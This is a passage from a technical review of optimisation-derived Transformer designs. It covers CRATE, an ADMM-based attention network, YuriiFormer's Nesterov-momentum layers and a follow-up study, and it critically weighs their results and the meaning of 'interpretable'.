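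The layers then have to lower $R^c(Z)+\lambda\|Z\|_1$. Bai and colleagues use the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), which splits a problem into easier parts and makes their solutions agree. The network carries the tokens $Z$, a sparse copy $V$ and a running record $B$ of the disagreement between them. With $A(Z)$ for the output of CRATE's tied attention, one layer computes

$$\begin{aligned}Z^{\ell+1}&=(1-a-b)\,Z^\ell+a\,A(Z^\ell)+b\,(V^\ell-B^\ell),\\ V^{\ell+1}&=\operatorname{ReLU}(Z^{\ell+1}+B^\ell-\tau),\\ B^{\ell+1}&=B^\ell+Z^{\ell+1}-V^{\ell+1},\end{aligned}$$

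where $a$ and $b$ are learned and $\tau$ is a threshold. For example, suppose an entry of $Z$ is $-0.5$ and its record is zero. The sparse copy is then 0 and the record becomes $-0.5$, so the next layer pulls the entry towards $V-B=0.5$, out of the negative range. The ReLU is all that remains of the sparse-coding block. The layer has no dictionary and no feed-forward weights.

The table compares this network with CRATE and with an earlier attention-only network that Wang, Lu and colleagues derived from denoising. Bai and colleagues trained all three with LeJEPA and measured the accuracy of a linear classifier on the frozen features.

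| Network (Base size) | Parameters (millions) | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRATE | 21.4 | 89.18 | 63.56 |
| ADMM network | 14.4 | 88.88 | 63.54 |
| Earlier attention-only network | 14.4 | 84.20 | 57.48 |

The ADMM network matches CRATE with a third fewer parameters and less than half the computation. After pretraining on ImageNet and full fine-tuning on the two small datasets, the ADMM network scored about 0.8 points below CRATE on each. CRATE's dictionary therefore adds little on these tasks.

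All three networks were trained with the same loss, so the experiment does not test whether a matching loss helps. To test that, Bai and colleagues would also have to train the ADMM network with an unrelated loss. They credit the ADMM network's lead over the earlier attention-only network to the principle behind its derivation, but it also has a ReLU and two extra streams of vectors, either of which might account for the difference. In another of their tests, replacing every feed-forward block of an ordinary ViT-Small with a bare ReLU barely changed CIFAR-10 accuracy (93.7 against 93.6 per cent). The modified network started from pretrained weights and learned partly from another model's outputs, so the comparison isn't matched, but it suggests that accuracy on CIFAR-10 depends little on feed-forward blocks.

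The match between loss and layers is also incomplete. In CRATE, $R$ measures how spread out the tokens of one image are, while LeJEPA's term measures how spread out the embeddings of different images are. Suppose there are four images in two dimensions, and all the tokens of each image lie at a single point, with the four points at $(\sqrt2,0)$, $(-\sqrt2,0)$, $(0,\sqrt2)$ and $(0,-\sqrt2)$. If each image's embedding is the same point as its tokens, the variance across images is 1 in every direction, which is ideal for the covariance part of the loss. But the tokens within each image have collapsed, which $R$ was meant to prevent. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the two terms need not apply to the same matrix.

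The network probably also keeps the free output matrix. The derived layer needs only the bases $U_k$, which would total about 7 million parameters across 12 layers of width 768 if the heads together have the usual width. The reported 14.4 million is about twice that, which would fit a second matrix of the same size in each layer.

### Changing the update rule

CRATE replaces both blocks of the Transformer. A less drastic use of the optimisation view keeps them, treats their outputs as descent directions and changes only how the network adds these to the tokens. An ordinary layer, which simply adds them, then corresponds to gradient descent. *YuriiFormer* replaces it with Nesterov's accelerated method of 1983, which keeps a velocity built up from earlier steps. For the attention block, the update is

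$$M^{\text{new}}=\operatorname{norm}\big(\beta M+\gamma\,\mathrm{Attn}(Z+\mu M)\big),\qquad Z^{\text{new}}=Z+M^{\text{new}},$$

where $M$ holds one velocity for each token, "norm" is layer normalisation, and $\beta$, $\gamma$ and $\mu$ are learned numbers. The block looks ahead by computing attention at $Z+\mu M$, roughly where the tokens are heading. The feed-forward block follows the same rule. With $\mu=0$, the method is heavy-ball momentum, which has a velocity but doesn't look ahead.

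The experiments trained networks on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories, and on OpenWebText. The baseline was nanoGPT, a widely used implementation of GPT-2. All networks received the same batches in the same order. The table gives the best validation loss.

| Data and baseline size | Ordinary | Heavy ball | Nesterov |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories, 124 million | 1.106 | 1.083 | 1.078 |
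| OpenWebText, 124 million | 2.990 | 2.925 | 2.920 |
| OpenWebText, 354 million | 2.758 | 2.705 | 2.702 |

On OpenWebText, Nesterov's method lowered perplexity by about 7 per cent for the small model and 5 per cent for the medium one. The small model's accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages, rose from 30.0 to 31.8 per cent, with a standard error of 0.5 points.

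A group at Carnegie Mellon confirmed the effect in *Momentum Streams for Optimizer-Inspired Transformers*, where the Nesterov network had a loss of 2.941 on OpenWebText and the ordinary one 3.008. The best of the group's own designs, a triple-momentum network that also learns how far the tokens move along the velocity, had a loss of 2.934. It still beat the ordinary network when the group halved the main learning rate or trained the weights with a different optimiser, though changing the optimiser reduced its lead from 0.074 to 0.041. In three runs on TinyStories, it led by 0.031 on average, and each network's loss varied by less than 0.003 between runs.

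### Is it the optimiser or the extra path?

In theory, momentum helps most when an objective is much steeper in some directions than in others. If the curvature of a quadratic function varies by a factor of $\kappa$, each step of gradient descent with the best fixed step size multiplies the error by $(\kappa-1)/(\kappa+1)$ in the worst case. Momentum can reduce this factor to $(\sqrt\kappa-1)/(\sqrt\kappa+1)$. With $\kappa=100$, the factors are 0.98 and 0.82, so after 12 steps gradient descent may still have 79 per cent of the original error, and momentum only about 9 per cent, up to a constant factor.

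This argument requires every layer to take a step on the same function, which layers with separate weights need not do. It also leaves out the normalisation of the velocity. With ordinary momentum, the steps shrink near a minimum because the gradient shrinks. A normalised velocity stays nearly the same length even when the gradient is small, so the tokens can settle only if the learned factors shorten the steps in later layers. *YuriiFormer* describes optimisation algorithms as "design analogies rather than literal solvers" and does not assume that a Transformer consistently lowers one energy.

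The velocity also gives the network a second residual path that carries earlier results forward, which might help even if no block outputs a gradient. Ignoring normalisation, the tokens receive each block's output once at full strength and then again after every later block, with weights $\beta,\beta^2,\beta^3$ and so on. With $\beta=0.5$, these contributions add up to twice the original output.

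Several results fit this simpler explanation. Heavy-ball momentum alone accounts for 0.063 of the 0.074 gained by the triple-momentum network, so the refinements that distinguish accelerated methods matter little. *YuriiFormer* also includes a network modelled on a method for simulating mechanical systems, which has a velocity but was not designed to minimise anything. This network subtracts the blocks' outputs from the velocity, whereas the Nesterov network adds them. Its loss on TinyStories was 1.080, almost the same as the Nesterov network's 1.078. The sign makes no difference because training can reverse the blocks' outputs.

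Other ideas from optimisation did not transfer. Adam, one of the most successful methods for training weights, divides each coordinate of a step by the typical size of its recent gradients. Within the layers, this rescaling raised the loss from 3.008 to 3.015 without momentum and from 2.945 to 2.991 with it. *Momentum Streams for Optimizer-Inspired Transformers* attributes this to normalisation, which already makes the coordinates similar in size and then removes any overall rescaling. That is plausible, but explaining both the success of momentum and the failure of Adam after the fact does not test a risky prediction about either.

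The networks being compared also differ in parameter count. Each token's velocity starts from its own learned vector, which requires a second embedding table of about 39 million parameters in the small model. *YuriiFormer* leaves this table out when it describes the networks as equal in size. To check the table's effect, the Carnegie Mellon group widened the ordinary network to 163 million parameters, the size of the triple-momentum one. This closed about 40 per cent of the gap on TinyStories. Adding layers to reach a similar size closed about 90 per cent, but that run was interrupted, which makes its result less reliable, and the deeper network needs more computation.

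The result with extra layers is consistent with both explanations. A faster algorithm should reach in 12 steps what a slower one reaches in 18, but almost any improvement to a network can have the same effect as adding layers. Removing the second embedding table while keeping the velocity would separate two of the possible causes, but the Carnegie Mellon group leaves this test to future work. A stricter control would add a second path of the same size, with learned mixing weights that don't correspond to any optimiser.

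The group also found that momentum networks reach flatter minima of the training loss, where small changes to the weights raise the loss less, and suggested this is one reason for their advantage. Its own experiment counts against this explanation, because sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that seeks flat minima, cut the curvature of the triple-momentum network by more than half, but the validation loss rose slightly, from 2.934 to 2.940.

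These experiments show that classical optimisation is a useful source of designs. They are weak evidence that the blocks compute gradients of an energy, because they do not measure an energy or compare the blocks with one. Xu and colleagues ran a more specific test, in which they added a second step on a stated energy.

### Two meanings of "interpretable"

If derived networks are at best about as accurate as ordinary ones, the case for them depends largely on interpretability. Yu and colleagues call a network white-box if "the motivation and structure of each network layer is well understood". This is mathematical interpretability, which means knowing what each layer is for. It differs from semantic interpretability, which means knowing what the learned quantities represent, such as whether an attention head responds to legs or a neuron to dates.

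A network can be mathematically interpretable without being semantically interpretable. Someone who understands every line of a clustering program still has to look at the data to find out what the clusters contain. Likewise, we know from the derivation of CRATE that head $k$ compresses tokens towards the subspace spanned by $U_k$, but not whether that subspace represents fur, edges or the left side of the picture. Yu and colleagues had to inspect attention maps to find heads that attend to animals' legs, as they would have done for an ordinary Transformer.

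Replacing $U_k$ with $U_kQ$, where $Q$ is any $p\times p$ orthogonal matrix, leaves the coding rate, the attention scores and the derived output unchanged. The objective can therefore give meaning only to the subspace that the columns of $U_k$ span, not to the individual columns.

A derivation can still make semantic interpretation easier by favouring groups or sparse codes. Bai and Ma's neuron scores and the object outlines in CRATE's attention maps give some support for this. But a network that follows its derivation more closely need not be easier to interpret semantically. CRATE-α is further from its derivation than CRATE, yet its token vectors outline objects slightly better. On the MaskCut test, CRATE-α-Base's outlines had an average precision of 1.1 out of 100 and CRATE-α-Large's had 1.4, compared with 1.0 for CRATE-Base.
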